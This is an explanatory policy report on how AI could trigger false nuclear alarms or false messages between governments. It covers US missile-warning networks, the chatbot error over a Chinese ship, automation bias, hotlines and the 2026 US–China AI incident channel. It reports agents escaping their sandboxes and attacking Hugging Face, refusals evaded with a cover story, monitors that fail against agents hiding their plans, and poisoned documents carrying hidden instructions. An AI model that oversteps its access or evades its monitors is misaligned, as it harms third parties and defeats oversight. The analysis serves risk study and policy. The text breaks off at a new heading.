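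Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and add separate software to block them. The people behind the espionage campaign got past Claude's refusals with a cover story. During the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI turned off some of its safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but the attack arose during testing, which companies that build dangerous models have to do.

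Monitoring has improved since July. OpenAI is using more computing power for AI systems that read agents' reasoning and flag misconduct. This should work fairly well on agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which discussed their plans openly, but it would work badly on an agent that had learned to hide its plans. The improved monitor was also tuned with knowledge of the incident it was tested on, so its success there is only weak evidence that it would catch future incidents.

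As a last resort, a developer can stop training or running a model. After the July attack, OpenAI restricted access to the research model responsible and delayed its largest training runs, and in September it paused training of its latest models. It said that it would resume only with additional safeguards and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Pauses prevent harm while they last, but both of these came after the agents had acted. Problems may also recur when work resumes. After the repairs of early July, agents found another way onto the internet one day after the tests restarted.

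### Would any of this work behind an air gap?

Sceptics have a strong case that these results do not apply to a missile-warning network. The simulated networks had no defenders. The claim about Mythos comes second-hand from a senator, and the official who corrected it spoke only of finding flaws. Hugging Face and the government websites were on the internet, where an agent can reach them at any time and look up how their software works. An agent could probably do neither with an isolated warning network. The Hugging Face agents also needed several days, a constant connection to models running in OpenAI's data centres, and help from hundreds of other agents. An air gap would deprive an intruder of all this.

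They were not stealthy either. Their activity was so heavy that on 4 July it knocked out the internal service they were using to communicate. Staff on a warning network would probably notice a failure like that, but it could also cut off real warnings.

OpenAI had believed its agents were isolated. Their sandboxes had one permitted connection, to a service that supplied software, and the agents escaped through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Military networks also have permitted connections, such as cross-domain guards, so the incident is a reason to worry about networks that are isolated apart from a few exceptions. It matters much less for a network with no permanent outside link, where a person would have to bring in the agent or its code.

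Sceptics are also right that no agent in these tests or incidents attempted the hardest part, which is faking a missile attack that satellites, radars and several command posts would all appear to confirm. On the evidence so far, AI has made the first of the four conditions for harm, getting access, considerably more likely on connected networks and perhaps slightly more likely on isolated ones. The altered transcripts provide some evidence on the second condition, but from a far easier setting.

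AI can also disrupt a warning network without entering it, by prompting repairs that go wrong. Defenders now use AI to find flaws faster than ever and are hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed such repairs for outages at banks, technology companies and airlines in November 2026, because systems were "not coming back as expected". US officials also said repairs to an aviation communications network were a likely reason aircraft were grounded that month, according to Associated Press. Warning systems need repairs too, and a hurried one can fall short, as NORAD's first fix for the false missile counts did in June 1980.

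## AI tools used inside military networks with permission

An AI system that the armed forces have installed on a military network already has an account and access to data. It therefore meets the first of the four conditions for harm, getting access, without having to break in. Its users also expect its output to be useful, which makes them more likely to accept a false result as genuine. The best-known near miss of this kind began when an analyst asked a chatbot about a cargo ship.

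### Where the tools are and what they do

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched it in December 2025 and, according to The New Republic, promoted it for research, formatting documents and analysing video and images. More than 1.3 million people used it within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. That is a large share of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million staff, but they averaged only about 15 to 75 prompts each, so many were probably still learning what the models get wrong.

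GenAI.mil handled only unclassified information when it launched. In January 2026 Hegseth published a strategy to give the whole workforce advanced AI tools "at all classification levels", according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. By March, Anthropic's models were already running on several classified networks. In June President Donald Trump ordered security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

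The danger of an installed tool depends largely on its job. Some tools sort sensor data, so people see only the signals the software selects. In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, described trials in which machine learning searched satellite images and other data for changes, such as a change in the number of cars in a car park. He said this could give leaders days of warning that a rival was preparing to act. According to Fortune (2024), the contractor Rhombus Power claims to alert government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, but it will not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check how often its alerts are wrong.

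Both examples concern preparations before a launch. There is no public evidence that a language model helps assess whether a missile already in flight threatens North America. AI is more likely to be used in air defence, in the Cloud One application that combines radar feeds for NORAD's sectors, because it is meant to help officers make sense of more data than they could read alone.

Language models are mostly used to summarise documents, answer questions about them and draft reports. An experienced operator may notice that a mistake in sorted radar data looks odd, but a false sentence from a language model is harder to spot because it reads as smoothly as a true one.

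A tool that proposes targets or recommends other actions affects decisions more directly. US forces already use AI to identify possible targets, and Hegseth said during the war with Iran that they were using "every tool of AI", according to The New Republic. Researchers have tested language models as advisers in simulated crises, but there is no public evidence that any government uses one to advise on nuclear strikes.

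An agent that can send messages is the most direct threat, because a mistaken message can reach the recipient before anyone has reviewed it. The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications to the State Department did this. No public evidence suggests that an AI system can release missile warnings by itself, but giving an agent an email account on a military network would be an ordinary administrative decision, and few people would think of it as a nuclear matter.

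### The Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The false report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which directs units such as the Navy SEALs. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified what the ship was carrying. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated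 it.

Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the intelligence more closely. They found that a chatbot had helped produce it and was wrong about the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

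All of this comes from unnamed CNN sources, and some details have more support than others. Four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were airborne. Most headlines used one person's opinion that the report "almost started a war". Many other outlets repeated CNN's reporting, but this adds no confirmation.

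The Pentagon has not confirmed any of the story. It did not answer CNN before publication. Afterwards an official told The Daily Beast that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", but neither denied the story nor commented on specific reports or alleged operations (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The department gave the news agency Europa Press much the same statement, according to Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026), which added that China had not commented.

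Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked that the departments' inspectors general investigate, with unrestricted access. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the senators' material does not independently establish what happened. The senators sit on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence, so they may know more, but they relied on public reports in the letter.

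Missing details make it hard to judge how worrying the case is. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented something or misread an ambiguous entry, such as a part with both civilian and nuclear uses. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government product. The difference may not matter much, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

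Knowing why officials looked again would be more useful. If a routine review before every boarding caught the mistake, it would probably catch the next one too, but if somebody just happened to be suspicious, the catch was luck. Either way, officials had time to check because a cargo ship moves far more slowly than a missile.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) complained that people were transfixed by the idea of rogue AI while ignoring an incident that could have led to human extinction. This overstates the risk, because extinction would have required China to answer a boarding with force and both governments to keep escalating until one used nuclear weapons. But Biddle is right that no AI went rogue. The chatbot answered a question from someone who was allowed to ask it, and people made every decision after that.

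### How a false statement survives

First, the model may invent a false statement. Language models write by predicting plausible text, so they may fill a gap in the evidence with something that only sounds right, which is usually called hallucination. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in US intelligence since the tools became common. The newest models invent less than older ones, but this leads people to check less carefully, because they get used to long runs of correct answers.

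A model can also reason correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion because its data is bad. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran. If that is what happened, a better model might not have helped.

An adversary could deliberately feed bad data to an AI tool that mixes public and secret sources, as the chatbot in the ship case did. Anyone can publish a false document online, and that document could shape a classified report without the adversary breaking into a classified network. A cross-domain guard would not catch the falsehood. The document could also contain hidden instructions for the AI model. There is no sign of either kind of manipulation in the ship case, which resulted from an honest mistake.

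Fear of manipulation also does some harm, because a commander who no longer trusts what appears on a screen may dismiss a real warning. In August 2026, Defense One (2026) reported a speech by Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command. He praised AI for speeding up intelligence work but warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

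Uncertainty also tends to disappear as a report moves up the chain of command. US intelligence standards require analysts to explain how sure they are and how good their sources are, but an analyst who relies on a chatbot may not know either. Suppose the intercepted message about a ship has an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, and the chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of reading it correctly. A conclusion that depends on both has a 48 per cent chance of being well founded. A commander who receives one sentence stating that the ship carries nuclear components sees none of these figures. Using AI to format the final report probably made this worse in the ship case, because a report in the standard format looks as though somebody has already done the standard checks.

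If another analyst's AI tool then found the false report in a database and cited it, a reader might mistake the citation for a second, independent source.

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when their own judgement or other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a fatal example on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had very little time, believed the classification and fired, killing the two airmen aboard.

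In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could receive advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers varied how competent that adviser was said to be.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected trust.

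The participants were members of the public looking at pictures with no lives at stake, so the results can't show how often a trained warning officer would defer to a machine. They do suggest that a short introduction to AI could make overconfidence worse, and GenAI.mil has given more than a million people that kind of introduction. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, and some officials said that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster.

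Distrust can protect people too. Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 partly because the system was new. If the system had given correct answers for ten years, he might have believed the alarm.

### Human control over what?

General Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop, and said in 2024 that Strategic Command must never allow AI to make decisions about nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress called for human action in carrying out a president's decision and said that AI should not compromise the working of nuclear weapons or the validation of messages from command authorities.

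In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter wording for the next act. It would categorically ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee also wanted a central record of AI failures and near misses, which would presumably include the case of the Chinese ship. Both proposals need more than committee approval to become law.

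When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement and included no means of verification. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, which is not binding.

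One objection is that most of these commitments require a human to make the final decision but leave the earlier steps unprotected. If a false assessment written by AI misled a president into ordering a launch, the commitments would still have been met, because a human made the decision.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25, on the use of AI by security agencies, along with a framework of prohibited uses. The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to steps before the decision, plausibly including the assessment of a missile warning.

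Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but a classified annex is due within 90 days and may contain a rule similar to the framework's. The original wording of that rule came from a separate policy document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Practice inside Strategic Command may not have changed. Still, a classified rule would do little to reassure foreign governments, because they couldn't read it.

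| Commitment | The launch decision | The information behind it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Command's policy | Yes | No specific rule made public | Command policy |
| Defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Yes | Covers messages from commanders, not warnings to them | Declaration of policy |
| Biden administration's framework, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Apparently rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Political statement |
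| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Partly, since it concerns the whole command system | Not binding; US and Russia opposed |
| Senate committee text, 2026 | Yes | Not in the ban itself | Proposal |

The objection is largely right about the public rules, and it became stronger in June 2026. But restoring the old rule would not be enough. The analyst in the ship case and the commanders who sent up the aircraft were all humans in the loop, but nobody compared the claim with the original evidence before acting on it. A useful rule would require that comparison and would make analysts label any finding that came from AI. CNN's sources said there was no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

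Trump's memorandum includes some safeguards. It calls for AI to be reliable and controllable, orders agencies to develop testing methods, and keeps commanders accountable for how their staff use it. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks any standard should be judged by whether the government can verify it. Accountability is also limited in this setting because it mostly works after a mistake has been made. Knowing that he will answer for mistakes gives a commander a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help him tell which sentence in a report is false.

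The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the "always" half of the always/never requirement, which a supplier could threaten by switching off a system in wartime. But it means that a developer who discovered a dangerous fault could not stop the model on its own authority, the way OpenAI stopped its own models after the Hugging Face attack.

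### Could AI reduce false alarms?

Keeping AI out of warning systems altogether would have a downside, since some past false alarms look like problems that software could help with. In 1995, Norway's notice about its research rocket had already reached Moscow, and a program that matched radar tracks with such notices might have shown it to the crew within seconds. Image recognition trained on years of satellite data might be better than the Soviet software of 1983 at telling sunlight on clouds from a rocket plume. Faster processing would also give the president more time to think, perhaps a fifth more if it saved two minutes.

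Not all of this needs AI. An ordinary program could have detected in June 1980 that the missile counts were changing erratically and that the command posts disagreed, and it would have been much easier to test than an AI system.

Testing is the main difficulty, because real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. At the rate Hayes cites for the Colorado satellite base, staff see very roughly 10,000 launches a year. An AI tool that judged 99.9 per cent of them correctly and called the rest attacks would raise about ten false alarms a year, several times as many as NORAD's computers did around 1980. To raise only one false alarm in ten years, the tool could make no more than one such mistake in 100,000 launches. To be 95 per cent confident that it was that good, engineers would need to observe about 300,000 launches without a mistake, which would take 30 years.

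Simulations could speed this up, but they contain only the situations their designers thought of. A model taught to recognise a nuclear missile attack would have a similar limitation, since it would have to learn from invented examples. In 1979, NORAD's staff mistook a simulated attack for a real one because it was realistic, and a model trained on such data might do the same.

An AI tool's place in the network matters as much as its accuracy. A model that merged satellite and radar data, or that every command post shared, would have the same weakness as shared processing software, because one error could make separate checks seem to agree.

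It would be safer to run the tool alongside the existing checks, with its own access to the raw sensor data, and let it flag a warning as doubtful but not issue or delete one. It might then have flagged the false alarm over the Norwegian rocket, and it could not have started an alarm itself. It could still do harm by flagging a real attack as doubtful. Its agreement with a warning would also be a poor reason for staff to skip calling the sensor sites, especially if they were used to it being right.

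## Official lines between governments and how a false message is disowned

A foreign government that receives a false American message has to judge it, perhaps within minutes, by the channel that delivered it and by whatever the government can learn from its own sensors and diplomats. An American commander who doubts an AI-written report can ask for the evidence behind it, as officials eventually did in the case of the Chinese ship, but the foreign government cannot.

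### The lines between Washington and Moscow

A hotline is a direct official line between two governments for use in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It carries written messages, which leaders can reread and translators can check, although films show it as a red telephone. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the original transatlantic cable and radio circuits, and the two satellite circuits that the governments agreed to add in 1971. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, the American terminal is in the National Military Command Center. This Pentagon command post would also pass on a nuclear order.

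The line is for the two heads of government, though military operators handle the messages. Originally, each country prepared encryption tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them to the other through its embassy. If a message decoded properly, it had come from somebody with the matching tape. The equipment has changed several times, and the present encryption is secret. Operators exchange test messages around the clock, traditionally once an hour and often using passages from literature. These tests show that the line works and the right terminal is at the other end, but not that a president has approved a particular message.

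Leaders first used the hotline in 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. After a false alarm, a government might likewise have to explain a military movement before the other side misreads it.

Routine messages go through risk reduction centres, permanently staffed government offices that exchange agreed military notifications with other states. Under a 1987 agreement, the American centre is at the State Department and the Russian one at the Ministry of Defence. Their staff send notices in set formats over a dedicated link, so a notice that arrived by another route would look suspicious. According to Russia Matters, the two governments did not intend the centres to manage crises.

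The centres mainly handle notices of missile tests. Since 1988 each country has had to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range missile from land or a submarine, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. A protocol published by the United Nations also routes launch notices under a 1971 agreement through the centres. A warning officer who has received a notice has good reason to doubt that the launch is an attack, but in 1995 Norway's notice of a launch did not reach the Russian radar crews.

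In 2013 the two governments decided to use the centres' link for cyber incidents as well. Russia Matters lists the working group behind this as suspended after the Ukraine crisis. It also reports that President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Russia against disrupting the US election by hacking, though some press accounts say the message went over the centres' link.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Data exchange under the treaty had already broken down. Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the United States then stopped sharing missile locations and flight data, according to The Star's *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The hotline and the 1988 launch notices rest on separate agreements. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk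 Reduction* (2026) described Russian officials as still committed to launch notices and crisis communication. Russia's foreign ministry said in June that the hotlines were working, according to Москва 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают работать* (2026). A false claim seems unlikely, because regular tests would reveal a dead line to the American operators.

Senior commanders can also talk again. In February the United States and Russia agreed to restart the high-level military contacts they had suspended shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Crane's *US and Russia agree to restart military-to-military talks*. In October a Russian deputy foreign minister said that an emergency channel with NATO worked, according to RT's *Грушко подтвердил наличие канала экстренной связи России и НАТО* (2026). The Kremlin's spokesman said in July that officials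 could quickly arrange a call between the presidents if necessary (Mussa, *Кремль*, 2026), but that may take longer than using a line that is always staffed.

### Beijing, and the line between India and Pakistan

The United States and China agreed on a telephone line between their presidents in the late 1990s and one between their defence ministries in 2008. The defence line carries encrypted speech, so the person answering can recognise a voice and ask questions. But officials usually have to agree to a call before it happens, whereas a written message can arrive without the recipient's agreement.

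In addition to the defence line, the United States and China have command-level military contacts, which they had resumed by early September 2026 after a two-year break, according to Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus*.

China has no regular arrangement for notifying the United States of missile launches, although it has had one with Russia since 2009. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. New Zealand said China informed Pacific nations two hours before the launch (Hürriyet Daily News, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*, 2026). The United States also complained of only a few hours' warning (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026).

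The State Department asked China for regular notices like those the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council had committed to, according to *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Khaliq and Gokce, 2026). China's defence ministry considered its notice a model of openness, according to *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (Global Times, 2026). Two hours' warning may be enough to tell a duty officer about a test, but leaves little time to query a notice that looks wrong. The United States has proposed launch notices and a crisis line for all five countries, but said in May that they had not agreed.

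The main military line between India and Pakistan links their directors general of military operations, the generals who run day-to-day operations. Their staffs normally speak every week, so a strange voice or an unusual request would stand out. On 10 May 2025 the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to end four days of fighting. Less public evidence is available about the line's condition in 2026. The Congressional Research Service confirms only that the two countries still have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, "among other measures".

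Governments that have an official line may not use it in time. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India admitted the mistake two days later, after Pakistan had made the incident public, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

### Forged, unauthorised or only observed

An AI system could mislead a foreign government by imitating an official message from outside government channels, by sending a false message through a genuine channel, or by causing a false alert at home that the foreign government notices. The home government would face different problems in each case.

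| Case | What the foreign government sees | What could expose it | Why a denial might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message from outside | A message that looks official but came by the wrong route | Missing codes, or no record at the genuine terminal | The recipient reacts before checking |
| Unauthorised message through a genuine channel | A message from the right terminal, in the right format | Someone who knows what the government really decided | The channel has just carried a false message |
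| False internal alert | Aircraft taking off, or unusual military radio traffic | The home country's own sensor checks | The home government may want to keep the alarm secret, or may not know what others saw |

An unauthorised message is the hardest kind of false message to disown because the checks on an official line test where a message came from, and this one came from the genuine source. The 1971 emergency notice, which carried a valid code word, misled American broadcasters for the same reason.

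A denial could also raise new doubts. The government has to admit that someone or something else used the line, and the recipient may then wonder who is sending the denial. Governments also sometimes have reasons to deny a genuine message. They may regret a threat, or want the other side to relax before an attack. The recipient cannot rule this out from the wording of the denial.

With a false internal alert, there may be no message to deny. The home government has to explain its own behaviour, and it may not realise it needs to. After the alarm of November 1979, it was Brezhnev who raised the matter.

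### Making a denial believable

If Moscow received an unauthorised message on an official line saying that the United States was about to attack, Washington would have to discover the message before it could disown it. An intruder might have hidden it from the American operators. Detection can also be slow, as when OpenAI took about nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The Russians would probably discover the problem first, by asking what the message meant, and their question would alert the operators. Much therefore depends on whether the recipient's first reaction is to ask.

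Washington would then need a second channel that the intruder did not control, for much the same reason that warning staff check satellite data against radar. The hotline and the risk reduction centre have terminals in different departments, generals can telephone each other, and an ambassador can deliver a note by hand. The note is slow but would be very hard for an AI agent to intercept. Public sources do not establish whether the electronic lines share cables, satellites or software.

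The denial also has to come from someone who would know what the government had decided. An operator can report that he did not send a message, but he cannot know whether the president secretly approved it. In a nuclear crisis, the recipient would want to hear from the president or from someone it already knew spoke for the president. A public denial would be somewhat more credible, because the president would find it harder to revive the threat afterward, but it would also reveal that an official line was not secure.

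Even a president's denial is weak evidence that a threat is false, since a state that meant to attack could issue the same denial. Suppose, for illustration, that the recipient thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real. It expects an innocent government to deny the threat every time, and a guilty one to deny it 80 per cent of the time. A denial then lowers the recipient's estimate only to about 8 per cent.

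If the recipient also sees that American bombers have stayed on the ground, its estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 2 per cent. This assumes that it would expect to see this nine times in ten from an innocent government and twice in ten from one about to attack. Visible restraint lowers the estimate far more than the denial does, because keeping bombers on the ground would put a government that was planning to attack at a disadvantage.

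Restraint is also hard to show in time. Commanders who find an intruder in their network have good reason to raise the alert level, and some preparations start automatically, as they did in June 1980. A foreign government may need hours to confirm that bombers have not moved, and it cannot see submarines at sea. If the false message announced an attack already on its way, the recipient's own satellites and radars would probably be a better check than anything Washington could do.

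### When nobody answers

A denial works only if the other government hears it, and China has several times refused to take American calls. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not answer. In August 2022 China cancelled talks between military commanders because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China declined and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

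The lines were working. Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China, so refusing a call is a way to apply pressure. Chinese officers may also need permission from political leaders before they can speak. Both practices would be dangerous after a false message, since a threat that seemed to come from Washington would anger Chinese leaders, giving them more reason to refuse calls, and they would have a lot to discuss in private before letting officers speak.

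None of these incidents involved an apparent nuclear attack, and Beijing might well answer if it thought missiles were coming. But if it didn't answer, the Americans could not tell whether China had rejected their denial or never heard it. They might start preparing for war, and China would then see those preparations instead of restraint.

### What states owe each other

The most relevant agreement dates from September 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each must also notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. Article 3 extends this to "signs of interference" with those systems or their communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.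 The two governments are supposed to rely mainly on the hotline for urgent notifications.

An AI agent inside a missile-warning network would fit the wording of the 1971 agreement quite well, although nobody had such a thing in mind at the time. The duty to report applies whoever caused the interference, so the United States could not stay silent just because the agent belonged to a private company. But each government judges for itself whether the danger is serious enough to report, and reporting it would mean telling a rival about a weakness in its own most sensitive network. The agreement doesn't cover China, which never joined it. Russia Matters lists the agreement as in force in January 2020, and neither side is known to have withdrawn since.

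Another agreement, from 1989, forbids interfering with command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. It covers the two countries' armed forces when they operate near each other in peacetime, so it would not apply to a company's AI agent working from a data centre.

International law has more general rules on attribution, or when an act counts as the act of a state. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in 2001 in a set of articles, which are not a treaty but which courts often rely on. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers had demanded money from a French citizen and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official position, even though they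 had no right to do what they did.

If an American officer sent an unauthorised threat through the hotline, it would legally count as an act of the United States. The president could truthfully say that he had not ordered it, but the United States would still be responsible for any unlawful harm. Politically, a government disowns a message by persuading others that it has no hostile plan. It can do this while accepting legal responsibility, and offering to pay for the damage might make the denial more convincing.

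A state is normally responsible for a private company's acts only if it instructed the company or controlled what it did, and the International Court of Justice has set a high standard for proving control. If no government told OpenAI's agent to enter Australia's Medicare portal, the intrusion itself was not an act of the United States. A government can still be at fault if it knows that someone is using its territory to harm another state and does nothing. The Court recognised a duty not to knowingly allow such use in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. A government may also become responsible if it later adopts the act as its own, for example by defending an intrusion because the results were useful.

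Responsibility is less clear when armed forces run the AI system, because the rules refer to persons and entities, and an AI agent is not an official or a legal person. The most natural reading is that the agent is equipment and the state is responsible for what its officers do with it, including results they did not expect. On that reading, a hostile act taken without a political decision, which Alpert described in The Straits Times, could still be an act of the state. A contractor's personal agent on a military network, such as the one at the Pentagon that WIRED's sources described, would be harder to classify, because a private person would be using a private tool for government work.

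The law probably wouldn't help much in the first hour after a false message arrived. The recipient would know that it came from an American military terminal long before anyone could find out whether an officer, a hacker or an AI agent had written it.

### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The next day China's State Council published an almost identical sentence about "AI incidents", quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese sentence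 did not use it. Both governments also announced a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

The announcement left out most of the details that would make the channel trustworthy. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it gave no starting date and did not define the incidents or the information that each side would share. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel. So it is unknown who may send a message or how the recipient would check it. Arab48 adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparatory talks, had spoken with Chinese officials before the summit about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

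Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about when the two governments should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the trigger to be more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

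Triolo's low threshold would produce more messages, mostly about minor incidents, but staff who exchanged routine reports every month would be better at recognising a strange one. He also pointed out that both governments would first need rules making AI companies report serious incidents to them. Without those rules, Washington might have nothing to pass on.

A working channel could help to disown a false message by giving the United States another route to Beijing and a familiar way to report that an AI system had acted without permission. But either government could also carry out a cyberattack on purpose and use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The recipient would want evidence, such as the agent's records, which might reveal how the sender's networks and models work. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

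Public progress has been slow since September. In early November Bessent said that the two countries were still "establishing" the channel (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026) and would continue the work in Shenzhen (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for better communication about AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

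Bessent described a firmer result the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would not prevent a false message, because an AI agent can send one without launching an operation. But it might make a denial slightly easier to believe, since Washington could remind Beijing that both had ruled out attacks by AI alone.

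Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), mentions neither AI nor crisis lines. It has no timetable, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

By early December, neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced that the AI channel was open. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month.

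## False messages that reached governments, and what AI changes

The best-known false messages reached governments through ordinary channels, not hotlines. In 2008 a hoaxer used an ordinary telephone, in 2016 a minister believed an invented news story, and in 2025 an impostor used an AI-generated voice on a messaging app. The 2008 call, made without AI, did by far the most damage.

### The call to Pakistan's president, November 2008

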